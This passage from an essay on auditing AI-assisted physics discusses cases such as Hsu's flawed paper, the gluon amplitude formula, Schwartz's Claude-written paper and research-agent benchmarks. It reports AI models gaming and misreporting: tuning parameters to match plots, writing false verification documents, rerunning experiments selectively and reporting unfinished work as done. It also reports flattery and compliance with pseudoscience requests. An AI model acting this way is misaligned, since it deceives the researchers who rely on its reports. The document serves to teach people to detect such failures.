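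where $Z$ is its spin along the vertical, +1 for up and −1 for down, and $\lambda$ is a constant. Before anyone measures, up and down are equally likely, so $\langle Z\rangle$ is zero and so is the Hamiltonian. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's is now down and $\langle Z\rangle$ is −1. Her measurement has switched on his Hamiltonian, however far away he is.

Alice can turn this into a signal by choosing her measurement direction. If she measures at 45 degrees to the vertical, Bob's spin ends up along the same tilted line, pointing one way in half the cases and the opposite way in the rest. The two cases have opposite values of $\langle Z\rangle$, so the Hamiltonian turns the spin around the vertical in opposite directions. After a quarter turn, it leans to the same side in both cases. If Bob then measures whether the spin points to that side, he gets a "yes" about 85 percent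 of the time. If Alice measures vertically instead, he gets a "yes" half the time. With enough pairs, he can work out her choice before light from her could reach him. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian would turn the spin in the same direction in both cases, the two orientations would stay opposite, and Bob would get a "yes" half the time whatever Alice did.

GPT-5's condition misses this because it involves no measurement on an entangled pair. Hsu's calculation assumed microcausality, the rule that the order of two operators makes no difference when light cannot connect their locations. He then argued that nonlinear evolution would break this rule over time, so the local nonlinear theory would violate the condition after all.

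Other physicists rejected that argument. *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026) argues that a local nonlinear term leaves microcausality intact, so the theory meets the condition. Diósi and Oppenheim disagree about what this means. Oppenheim holds that the theory violates the symmetry of relativity. Diósi holds that its equation respects the symmetry and that problems with cause and effect arise only when someone measures part of an entangled system. Either way, the condition doesn't rule out the theory Hsu wanted to exclude. Neither critic disputes the algebra leading to the condition, so checking that algebra again would not have exposed the problem.

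Testing the condition on theories with known answers would have exposed its flaw. The condition is supposed to detect nonlinearity, but $H_2$ violates it despite being linear, and Weinberg's theory, which is nonlinear and known to have problems, meets it. Hsu's paper reports the result for Weinberg's theory and then tries to argue around it.

Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of them identified the error until he pointed them to it. GPT-5.1 then told him that his challenge was "exactly the right one." These were the leading models of late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The journal's reviewers also missed the error and accepted the paper, and Oppenheim at first thought the paper unnecessary but not wrong. He added the more serious criticism to his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) after a closer look.

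Some physicists judged the paper more kindly. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, called the central idea neat and thought the condition could still be useful against theories whose nonlocality is hidden in their dependence on the state. David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran designed one such theory, which resembles the nonlinear version of $H_3$, to avoid faster-than-light signals. Hsu made a similar defense, replying to Oppenheim that researchers still propose nonlinear theories and that the new condition may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. Kajuri also raised a new objection. In 1998, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that the Tomonaga-Schwinger approach has problems in more than two dimensions, even for the simplest field. Hsu replied that their result concerns large changes in how one divides up spacetime, while his condition needs only small ones.

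The mathematician Peter Woit called the paper nonsense in a blog post, *Theoretical Physics Slop*. In the comments, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder found this somewhat harsh, since many human-written papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics also confuse nonlocality with nonlinearity. Hsu compares working with AI to collaborating with a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. To catch such mistakes, he had separate models check each other's work, which is less effective when the models miss the same errors.

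### A formula that could have failed its checks

Two months after Oppenheim's critique, another AI-assisted result in theoretical physics appeared, and it has held up. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the chance of each outcome of a collision from a quantity called an amplitude. A gluon's spin can point along its motion (plus) or against it (minus). According to textbooks, when one gluon is minus and all the others are plus, the amplitude is zero at "tree level," the simplest approximation. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found an exception.

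In the textbook argument, each of the $n$ gluons has a polarization vector, and every term in the amplitude multiplies each of these vectors by another polarization vector or by a momentum. One can choose the polarization vectors so that the product of any two is zero. A nonzero term would then need $n$ momenta, but each term contains at most $n-2$, so every term vanishes. This choice requires dividing by certain quantities that describe the angles between the gluons. The argument fails when the gluons line up in a special way that the paper calls "half-collinear," because these quantities are then all zero.

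The physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression already has 32 terms. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explains that GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions, found a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. The formula applies when one minus gluon decays into plus gluons:

$$A_{1\cdots n}=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

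$A$ is the amplitude with some standard factors removed. Each $\mathrm{sg}$ is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the gluons in its label, and $2\cdots m$ means the combined momentum of gluons 2 through $m$. Each bracket, divided by 2, is therefore −1, 0 or 1, and so is the product.

A pattern that holds in a few cases can easily fail in others. Joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. This suggests 32 regions for six points, but the maximum is 31. The gluon formula could have failed in the same way at seven gluons and beyond.

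The Berends-Giele recursion, a method from 1988, builds the amplitude for any number of gluons out of smaller pieces. It is equivalent to adding up every diagram, so it gives a definite answer in each case. The formula has no free parameters, so nobody could have adjusted it to hide a mismatch.

Weinberg's soft theorem provided another check. It says how an amplitude must behave as the energy of one gluon goes to zero. For the last gluon, the requirement is

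$$A_{1\cdots n}\;\to\;\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{sg}_{n-1,n}+\mathrm{sg}_{n,1}\right)A_{1\cdots n-1}$$

The last bracket in the formula, multiplied by its share of the factor in front, is $\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{n-1,n}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots n-1})$. Because momentum is conserved, $\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots n-1}$ equals $\mathrm{sg}_{n,1}$, so this is the factor that the theorem requires, and a formula with a different last bracket would have failed the check. The rest of the expression is the same formula for $n-1$ gluons.

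An internal OpenAI model spent about 12 hours on the problem and proved the formula. The physicists then took a week to break down the solution, check the calculations by hand and write the paper, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*.

Two of the paper's five authors worked for OpenAI, so confirmation by outsiders is valuable. Serrani and Skvortsov (2026), in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, obtained the same four-gluon amplitude using a different method, light-cone gauge. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026) recovers part of the expected amplitude from a calculation in curved spacetime. These results support the claim that the amplitudes are not zero, but the formula for any number of gluons depends on the proof and the recursion.

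Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out that the physicists picked the problem and the special alignment, drawing on earlier work by Witten and others. It says the model played a larger role than in the project Schwartz describes in *Vibe physics* (2026), where Claude carried out a calculation under close supervision. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys writes that he spent a PhD on such amplitudes and used the textbook result constantly without ever thinking to question it. He doubts that he could have found the proof without help.

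The special alignment requires two dimensions of time, or momenta that are complex numbers. It doesn't occur in ordinary spacetime, so no particle collider can observe it directly. The checks show that the formula follows from the accepted theory of gluons. That theory has separate experimental support, which a new theory of quantum gravity would not have.

### What strong calculation changes

Models have since become much better at calculations of this kind. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 unpublished problems from experts in many areas of theoretical physics. Each problem would typically take a world expert up to a day. Every problem had a numerical answer that was hard to guess, and the models could search the web and run programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems for less than $3 each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest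 model solved 21.

Astra's score was lower at first. Kagan-Kans reports that the researchers gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it seemed to have failed and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked, found that Astra had been right each time, and corrected their work. A sycophantic model would have agreed that it was wrong. One of the experts, Andreas Karch, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it has "something to say" about nearly all of them.

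An author can therefore give considerable weight to a current model's answer to a well-posed calculation. Such an answer has a high likelihood ratio, because a wrong result is rare and a wrong number is unlikely to match an independent one by chance. However, the researchers ran each model only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89 percent. Even if the true rate is 98 percent, a theory that depends on ten separate calculations would have all ten right only about 82 percent of the time.

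Two of the weaker models took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime and used them unchanged in a four-dimensional problem. Even Opus once used starting data from a related paper instead of the data in the question. An author should therefore check where each formula comes from and whether its conditions hold in the new theory.

The one problem that no model solved required finding an equation that would produce a given curve. This resembles finding the law behind a pattern, which people with speculative theories often ask a chatbot to do. But it was a single problem, and its solution involved some wordplay, so it is weak evidence that models are generally bad at this kind of task.

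The benchmark covers only the last stage of research. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues write that a physicist has to construct a theory, then ask the right question about it, then turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, which they say they cannot quantify, models often focus on uninteresting details when asked for new problems, and are poor at switching to a related problem when the first is too hard. Hsu's paper went wrong in turning the question into a calculation. It replaced "Is this nonlinear theory compatible with relativity?" with "Does this theory meet the Tomonaga-Schwinger condition?", and a model could have answered the second question perfectly.

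To check this step, an author can show only the calculation to a new session with an AI model and ask, "What question does this answer?" If the reply differs from the question the author meant to answer, the author should find out why. The author can also apply the calculation to theories whose status is already known, including at least one that should pass and one that should fail.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

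Some people go further and ask a model for a proof that a computer can check, usually written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author or a model writes out the definitions, assumptions, claim and every step of the proof, and Lean verifies that each step follows from what came before. A fluent but empty argument fails this check, so passing it is far better evidence that the mathematics is right than any model's opinion.

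A successful check shows that the claim follows from the definitions and assumptions, all as written in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that these match what the author meant. For example, a correct Lean proof that the nonlinear version of $H_2$ violates Hsu's condition would not establish whether nonlinearity caused the violation.

The assumptions may also be false. Suppose someone assumes that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Lean can verify a proof that every planet not on an exact circle would then either fall into the sun or escape. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is false because the assumption is wrong, and real planets follow elliptical orbits.

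In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, together with a formal proof. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that their solutions can "blow up," meaning that a smooth flow can develop infinite values in a finite time. The proof doesn't show that water can do this. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so the equations stop being accurate at very small scales, well before anything becomes infinite.

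Most physics is also hard to put into Lean. As Woit remarks in the comments on *Theoretical Physics Slop*, physics papers aren't written to be mathematically rigorous, so Lean has little to check. But the attempt can be useful even if it fails, because Lean accepts no unstated assumptions. The Chronoweave's author would have to write down what a moment is, how ties weaken and which clock measures their age. An experiment might contradict any of these that are assumptions about the world.

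The assumptions on the list can also contradict each other, which is a real danger when a chatbot has added to a theory over many weeks. In standard logic, anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept proofs of both the author's claim and its opposite. The author can guard against this by finding one example, even a web of only three moments, that satisfies every assumption.

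## Auditing evidence that the model produced

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that physicists have no tool that can check a simulation or data analysis the way Lean can check a proof, line by line. Mistaken physics or a small bug can still produce plausible-looking statistics. A chatbot can write a simulation within minutes, plot the result next to the theory, and report that the two agree. The result looks like an experiment but includes no physical measurements.

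This kind of agreement can arise in several ways. The program may already contain the conclusion. The model may adjust numbers until two curves match, or invent a term or a reference to make the argument work. The model may also write "verified" without checking anything. *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (2026) gives an example from a simulated researcher that trusted AI too readily. The task was to calculate the brightness of the matter around a black hole relative to the Eddington limit, the brightness above which the light would blow the matter away. The right answer was about 0.5, but the model gave 560 and added a note that it had confirmed the formula and units.

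### A simulation that contains its conclusion

Suppose the Chronoweave's author asks a chatbot to show by simulation that the energy of empty space fades. The chatbot writes a short program:

1. Put 1,000 ties, each with a strength of 1, into a region of space.
2. At every step, reduce the strength of each tie by 1 percent, because ties weaken with age.
3. At every step, enlarge the region by 4 percent, because the universe expands.
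4. Divide the total strength by the volume of the region to get the energy density.

After 50 steps, the density has fallen to 8.5 percent of its starting value. The chatbot plots a smooth falling curve and reports that the simulation confirms the theory.

A null test is a run on input that contains no effect, which a sound analysis must report as no effect. Here, the author sets the weakening to zero and runs the program again. The density should now stay constant, but it falls to 14 percent:

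$$\frac{0.99^{50}}{1.04^{50}}\approx 0.085\qquad\text{and, without weakening,}\qquad\frac{1}{1.04^{50}}\approx 0.141$$

Most of the fading comes from the expansion, because a fixed number of ties thins out as the region grows. The program shows fading whether or not ties weaken, so this result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The program also contradicts the theory. In the Chronoweave, the size of a region is the number of moments in it, so a growing region has to gain moments, and new ties with them. The author repairs the program by adding new ties at full strength in proportion to the growth. If $\rho_n$ is the density after $n$ steps, the next value is

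$$\rho_{n+1}=\frac{0.99\,\rho_n+0.04}{1.04}$$

The repaired program passes the null test. The author can then inject a known effect, which means putting in an effect of a chosen size and checking that the program returns the right amount. With 5 percent weakening, the 0.99 in the formula becomes 0.95, and the density should level off at 0.04 / 0.09, or about 44 percent. After 50 steps it has nearly done so:

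| Weakening per step | Density after 50 steps, original program | Density after 50 steps, repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| None (null test) | 14% | 100% |
| 1 percent (the theory) | 8.5% | 82% |
| 5 percent (injected effect) | 1.1% | 45% |

When ties weaken by 1 percent per step, the density in the repaired program levels off at 80 percent because new ties keep replacing the lost strength. The energy therefore doesn't fade away, and the chatbot's earlier equation, $e^{-t/\tau}$, does not follow from the theory. Even the repaired program only calculates what would happen at the 1 percent rate, which came from the chatbot.

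### The paper that Matthew Schwartz had Claude write

In March 2026, Schwartz, a Harvard professor of quantum field theory, published a detailed account on Anthropic's website of a model producing false support during real research. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a calculation and write a paper about it, limiting himself to giving it text instructions. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles after an electron and a positron collide. The usual approximations produce nonsense at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project aimed to fix the prediction there. Schwartz picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself so that he could check every step.

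By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and produced a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right, and the curves from the theory matched those from a standard simulation program, but Schwartz had not yet read the draft carefully.

He asked about a term, $\ln 3$, that looked wrong, and Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem." As he dug further, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. Most of the underlying mistakes were minor, and Claude fixed them over the next couple of days. When he then asked it to double-check, it found no more errors.

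The next fault was in a plot with an uncertainty band. Theorists estimate such a band by varying certain arbitrary choices in the calculation and seeing how far the answer moves. Schwartz had asked for three standard kinds of variation, but Claude left out the "hard" variation because it judged it too large. It then decided that the curve wasn't smooth enough and adjusted the curve too. The result looked just as a physicist would hope, and Schwartz called it "too good." He then concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

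The most serious error was at the beginning, in the factorization formula that the paper depended on. This formula splits the calculation into pieces that one can work out separately. Claude had carried it over unchanged from a different physical system. The formula looked natural, so Schwartz missed the error at first and needed hours to establish that this was the problem. He then told Claude that one part was wrong and that it had to derive the missing piece from first principles. Claude did so and corrected everything that followed.

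Limiting cases and similar consistency checks each exposed other bugs in the equations or the code. Claude did not know which checks to run, but it could do each one in about five minutes once Schwartz named it. Such a check would have missed one of Claude's shortcuts, which replaced a formula from the paper with a simple product of two factors. When the second factor is 1, the product automatically equals the first, so the program would reproduce the known result in that case even though the physics was wrong. Schwartz found the shortcut only after hours of debugging.

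Claude also wrote documents in which it claimed to verify its formulas, but they contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. When he challenged one of these documents, Claude replied, "This is not a verification." The draft also included, without a derivation, the claim that an effect grew in proportion to a certain quantity. When he asked Claude to start from scratch, it found that the effect grew with the square of a momentum.

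Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check detailed write-ups of each calculation. The models caught errors in each other's work, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed terms. None correctly applied MS-bar, the standard convention for subtracting infinities, and none could account for a leftover $\log 4\pi$. Models evidently share errors in long calculations as well as on short test questions.

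The corrected paper, published on January 5, 2026, contains a new factorization theorem and makes predictions that experiments can test. Schwartz reports that other physicists are using it and that a follow-up project is comparing it with data. He estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI. He is judging his own paper on the website of the company that makes Claude, though he also lists Claude's faults. The final plot looks similar to the one that Claude faked. Someone without his training could not have told them apart and would probably have stopped on the third day.

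### Whether newer models do better

Claude Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and its successors are more capable. Schwartz wrote in *Claude-shaped science* (October 2026) that models now know more and make fewer mistakes. He had used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found links to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these links were technically correct but uninteresting until specialists in those fields steered the work. Matt von Hippel, who writes the 4 gravitons blog, had challenged AI companies to do a calculation that physicists knew how to do in principle but could not do in practice. Claude completed it within about a month (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*).

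Experts who knew what a right answer should look like set both of these tasks. Results are worse when an agent (a model that runs programs and carries out a long task by itself) also has to report on its own work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems, mostly in physics, chemistry and materials science. Scientists had proposed each problem as a follow-up to their own work and set the conditions a good paper must meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the ones on honesty. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, the reported numbers did not match the agent's own records, and 68 described work as finished that the agent had not done.

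GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of its 15 papers without an honesty failure, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4, and the other six agents wrote none. Opus 5.5 still met 90 percent of the individual honesty conditions, compared with 65 percent for the older Opus 4.8, so newer models are improving. The grading was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition, and GPT-6 Astra was itself the judge. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the papers by the same rules, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had.

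Alfaqeeh's group also traced 256 reported figures by hand. About four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, measurement or experiment. Fewer were invented outright. Misattributed numbers are harder to catch than invented ones because a reader who searches the files for the reported value will usually find it. A simple automatic search of this kind accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers.

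Selective reporting is another way to overstate a result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Each model could use 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get some better scores by chance. If scores vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's average.

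The records of their reasoning show that Fable 5 and Sol both recognized that their reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described methods as new even though the models had based them on existing work. GPT-6 Astra later scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably learned in training, and did not say where the method came from. These results come from a single machine learning problem, but a physicist could be misled in the same way if a model reported only the best of many simulation runs.

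Adjusting parameters also remains a problem. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) supervised Claude over 57 sessions as it wrote a program to predict how galaxies cluster. Claude spent 33 of those sessions adjusting coefficients in a program whose structure could not represent the physics. Asking it to reconsider did not help. It redesigned the program only after Nguyen supplied the missing physical concept, and the finished version agreed with an established program to within about 1 percent. Nguyen also helped find two bugs by noticing that results had the wrong size. Tests that compared only the shapes of curves had missed these bugs. An author who sees two curves overlap should therefore ask whether the model rescaled either of them.

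### Agents with instructions to support a claim

Sometimes the model produces false support because the user asked for it. *PseudoBench* (June 2026) measured how readily research agents comply with such requests. It used 200 claims that either contradict basic science, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, or are untestable. It gave each claim and its supposed evidence to seven agents, which had to plan the research, write code and deliver a finished paper. Six agents ran on GPT-5.4 and one on Claude Opus 4.7. The average time per paper ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes.

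No agent scored above 27.4 percent on "resistance." This figure is easy to misread as the share of claims that an agent rejected. Its definition is

$$R=100-\frac{Q+A+P}{3}$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the paper as a piece of academic writing, $A$ is how closely it keeps to the claim and its evidence, and $P$ is how misleadingly persuasive it is, each out of 100. An agent that wrote an excellent paper refuting the claim might get 90 for quality and zero for the other two, and its resistance would be only 70. The direct measure of refusal is also low, however. No agent refused more than 4 percent of the tasks outright.

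The agents preserved claims about physics, engineering and earth science more faithfully (85.8 to 87.1 out of 100) than claims about mathematics or mysticism (73.5 to 74.9). The researchers suggest that an agent can check a mathematical claim by calculation, and that mystical claims don't fit the form of a scientific paper. A false physics claim comes with formulas and models that an agent can elaborate, and there is often no quick way to refute it.

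The researchers told the agents to choose methods favorable to the claim, not to check it against outside facts, and not to soften it. The scores therefore measure how well agents follow such instructions, and are weak evidence of how often they would defend a bad theory when asked an open question. When the researchers reran one agent, Codex, with neutral instructions, its persuasiveness score fell from 74.2 to 19.7, and it effectively abandoned the claim in 48.5 percent of its papers. The researchers count the other 51.5 percent as supporting pseudoscience, but this includes every paper above the lowest of five grades for preserving the claim, so some of them had probably weakened it.

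A user who asks a chatbot to "write a paper proving my theory" is giving it nearly the original instructions. Repeated prompting can have a similar effect. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports a test of 13 models on requests that ranged from innocent curiosity to fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once. When the conversation continued with replies as mild as "can you tell me more," every model eventually helped with at least some requests. Grok-4 wrote a machine learning paper with invented measurements, though it labeled the paper as fictional.

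### The audit

An author should keep a copy of the original program and its output, then take these steps:

1. List every assumption in the code. In a fresh session, have a model list each number that someone typed in, each approximation, and each place where the program discards, rescales or smooths anything.
2. Run a null test. In a simulation, switch off the effect. In an analysis of data, shuffle the values so that any real pattern disappears.
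3. Inject a known effect and check that the program recovers its size.
4. Change the input so that the claim should fail, for example by supplying data in which the energy of empty space grows.
5. Delete all intermediate results and rerun everything from the raw data. Ask how many runs the model made and what the others showed.
6. Open each citation and find the passage that supports the claim.
7. Have someone else rebuild the result from a written description, without seeing the code or the answer.

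An author who can't program can still audit some of this evidence by changing a number or swapping a data file. If the answer stays the same after the author replaces the data, the program is not using them.

The first step would have exposed both the smoothed curve and the missing uncertainty in Schwartz's plot, if the list was complete. But capable agents often leave assumptions unstated. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. Experts who reviewed a task on quantum entanglement found that the agents got the physics right but omitted important assumptions that a publishable paper should discuss. In two of three attempts, the agents also simulated the system correctly but overlooked a phase transition, an abrupt change in the system's behavior, in their own results.

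It helps to compare the list with the known problems of the approach. In November 2026, a Stanford physicist posted a paper claiming a quantum theory of gravity, and credited GPT-6 Astra. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) checked the paper against the problems that had stalled this approach in the 1980s. He concluded that it solved none of the big ones, sidestepped a few, and assumed away or failed to mention the rest.

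Injecting an effect works best when the people doing the analysis don't know about it. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO collaboration secretly added a fake gravitational wave signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and had a paper ready before they learned it was fake. An author can do this on a small scale by having a friend prepare several data files, some with an effect and some without, and asking the model to analyze them all the same way.

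Rerunning from the raw data matters because a model's own record of its work can be wrong. In one project that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four versions of a method at two settings, but the program that launched the runs included only one setting. Fable 5 then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of runs from the first program. The check reported "41/41" runs complete, although the model had never started four of the planned runs. The researchers read the records of 64 projects and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58. A user should compare the results with the original plan and check which run produced each important number. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) recommends accepting a number only if someone can trace it to code that ran, since the model may otherwise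 have produced it without running a calculation.

A model that checked the references in the *PseudoBench* papers flagged 3.9 to 18 percent of each agent's outside sources as probably invented. Claude Code's papers cited about ten outside sources each, and the checking model flagged 9.1 percent of them, or nearly one per paper. It may have mistaken some obscure real sources for inventions, which a reader can check by trying to open each flagged source.

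The last step checks the code, much as an independent second derivation checks the equations, and a separate agent can help with it. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) describes a physics project in which a reviewing agent noticed that two results said to agree within one standard error were actually 1.83 standard errors apart. Someone had also typed a number into a new figure that the program should have taken from the data.

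A model asked only to find faults will report some that are not real. In November 2026, a widely shared post presented 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had found in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that a computational astrophysicist looked at a few entries about papers he knew. He found that the first on the list, about whether simulations of galaxies matched observations, was not an error, although the paper's wording was perhaps generous. A null test that returns 14 percent is more useful than a long list of criticisms because anyone can repeat it.

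A theory whose evidence fails the audit loses that support, but it may still be right. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had been stuck for a couple of years on a mathematical question about jamming, in which a disordered system suddenly becomes rigid. *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) reports that the proof Claude gave them contained many errors. They saw that its approach was promising, worked it out themselves, and reached a surprisingly simple solution.

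## Finding a prediction that could fail

An audited simulation shows what a theory implies, but not whether the world behaves that way. To find that out, the author needs a discriminating prediction, which is a stated, measurable result on which the new idea and the accepted theory disagree. It consists of the quantity to be measured, the value the new idea gives and its uncertainty, the value the accepted theory gives, and the results that would count against the new idea.

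The Chronoweave's author doesn't have one yet, because "the energy of empty space fades" names a quantity but gives no value. The repaired simulation is a place to start. There, the energy density levels off at this share of its full value:

$$\frac{\text{growth}}{\text{growth}+\text{weakening}}$$

If growth slows from 4 to 3 percent while weakening stays at 1 percent per step, the share drops from 80 to 75 percent. The real universe's percentage growth per year has been falling for billions of years, even though distant galaxies are now speeding up. The repaired theory therefore implies that the energy density has been falling too, whereas in the accepted theory it stays constant.

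Between eight and nine billion years ago, the universe was growing twice as fast, in percentage terms, as it is today. Let $R$ be the energy density of empty space at that time divided by its density now. The accepted theory gives $R=1$. The Chronoweave gives about 1.2 if the fading time $\tau$ is 10 billion years, but nothing in the theory fixes $\tau$. $R$ could be anywhere from close to 1, if $\tau$ is very long, to close to 2, if it is very short. The theory therefore excludes only values below 1 or above 2, and a measurement of exactly 1 could never refute it, because the author could always make $\tau$ longer. To make a sharper prediction, the author has to derive $\tau$ from the theory, or fix it with one set of measurements and use it to predict another.

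The measurement also has to be precise enough to separate 1.2 from 1. An uncertainty of 0.2 would be too large, but an uncertainty of 0.05 would put the two values four standard errors apart.

### Risky predictions and ways around them

In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) argued that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who didn't know the theory would have expected to fail. Popper's example was the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars near the edge of the sun should appear shifted outward by 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's theory gives about half that if light falls like matter, and zero if gravity doesn't affect light. A clear measurement of either value would have refuted Einstein's theory.

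Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which traced behavior to feelings of inferiority. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. A chatbot can supply explanations like these for almost any theory and any result, so the author should ask it what the theory rules out before asking what the theory explains.

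The standard objection to Popper is that no theory makes predictions without auxiliary assumptions. To measure $R$, for example, astronomers may have to assume that exploding stars were as bright eight billion years ago as they are now. If the prediction fails, the author can blame this assumption and keep the theory. Mayo (2010) calls this the Duhemian problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. Sometimes an auxiliary assumption is at fault, as in 2011, when a poorly connected cable made neutrinos seem to travel faster than light.

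Changing an auxiliary assumption is reasonable if the new one can be checked separately. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune there. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it. Both assumptions were good science because astronomers could check them by looking for the planets.

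Supporters can also rescue a theory from a failed prediction without predicting anything new. Supersymmetry, which string theory relies on, gives every known particle a partner, but the Large Hadron Collider has found none. Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, point out that its supporters can always say the partners are too heavy for the collider to produce. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, accepts that such failures don't refute a theory this flexible, but argues that they should still lower confidence in it. Not finding the partners has to make the theory less likely if finding them would have made it more likely.

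The author can make it harder to explain away a failed prediction by listing the auxiliary assumptions in advance, with a way to check each one. If the prediction then fails and all the assumptions pass their checks, the theory is the most likely source of the error.

### What a free parameter costs

Suppose a measurement gives 2.1 ± 0.1. The accepted theory had predicted 1.7 and the new idea 2.0. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the likelihood ratio in favor of the idea is

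$$\frac{e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{2.1-2.0}{0.1}\right)^2}}{e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{2.1-1.7}{0.1}\right)^2}}=\frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-8}}=e^{7.5}\approx 1{,}800$$

Now suppose the idea has a free parameter that allows any value from 0 to 10, all equally likely. Its probability is spread over a range 100 times as wide as the measurement's uncertainty, so little of it falls near 2.1. The idea can still match the measurement perfectly, and a chatbot may well present that as a great success. But the idea's probability per unit is 1/10, compared with about 0.0013 for the accepted theory at 2.1, so the ratio falls to about 75. If the idea started with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, a ratio of 1,800 raises that to 64 percent, while a ratio of 75 raises it to only 7 percent.

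Both ratios depend heavily on the stated uncertainty:

| What the idea predicted | Ratio if the uncertainty is 0.1 | Ratio if it is really 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1,800 | 28 |
| Any value from 0 to 10 | 75 | 1.3 |

Experimenters can easily underestimate an uncertainty by this much. An author who compares a theory with published data should therefore find out what the error bars include.

A match with old data can still count as evidence if the theory could not be adjusted to fit the data. Astronomers had known for decades about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right value for it, and the theory had no parameter he could tune to get that value.

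The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, objects to relying on likelihood ratios at all, because a large ratio can favor an idea that nobody has tested well. In her account, data support a hypothesis only if it agrees with them and would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. Suppose a prediction passes if it lands within 0.1 of the measurement. If the accepted value of 1.7 is right, a prediction of 2.0 has only about a 2 percent chance of passing, so a pass supports it. The idea that allows any value from 0 to 10 would have passed whatever happened. Its ratio of 75 comes entirely from how poorly the accepted theory predicted the measurement.

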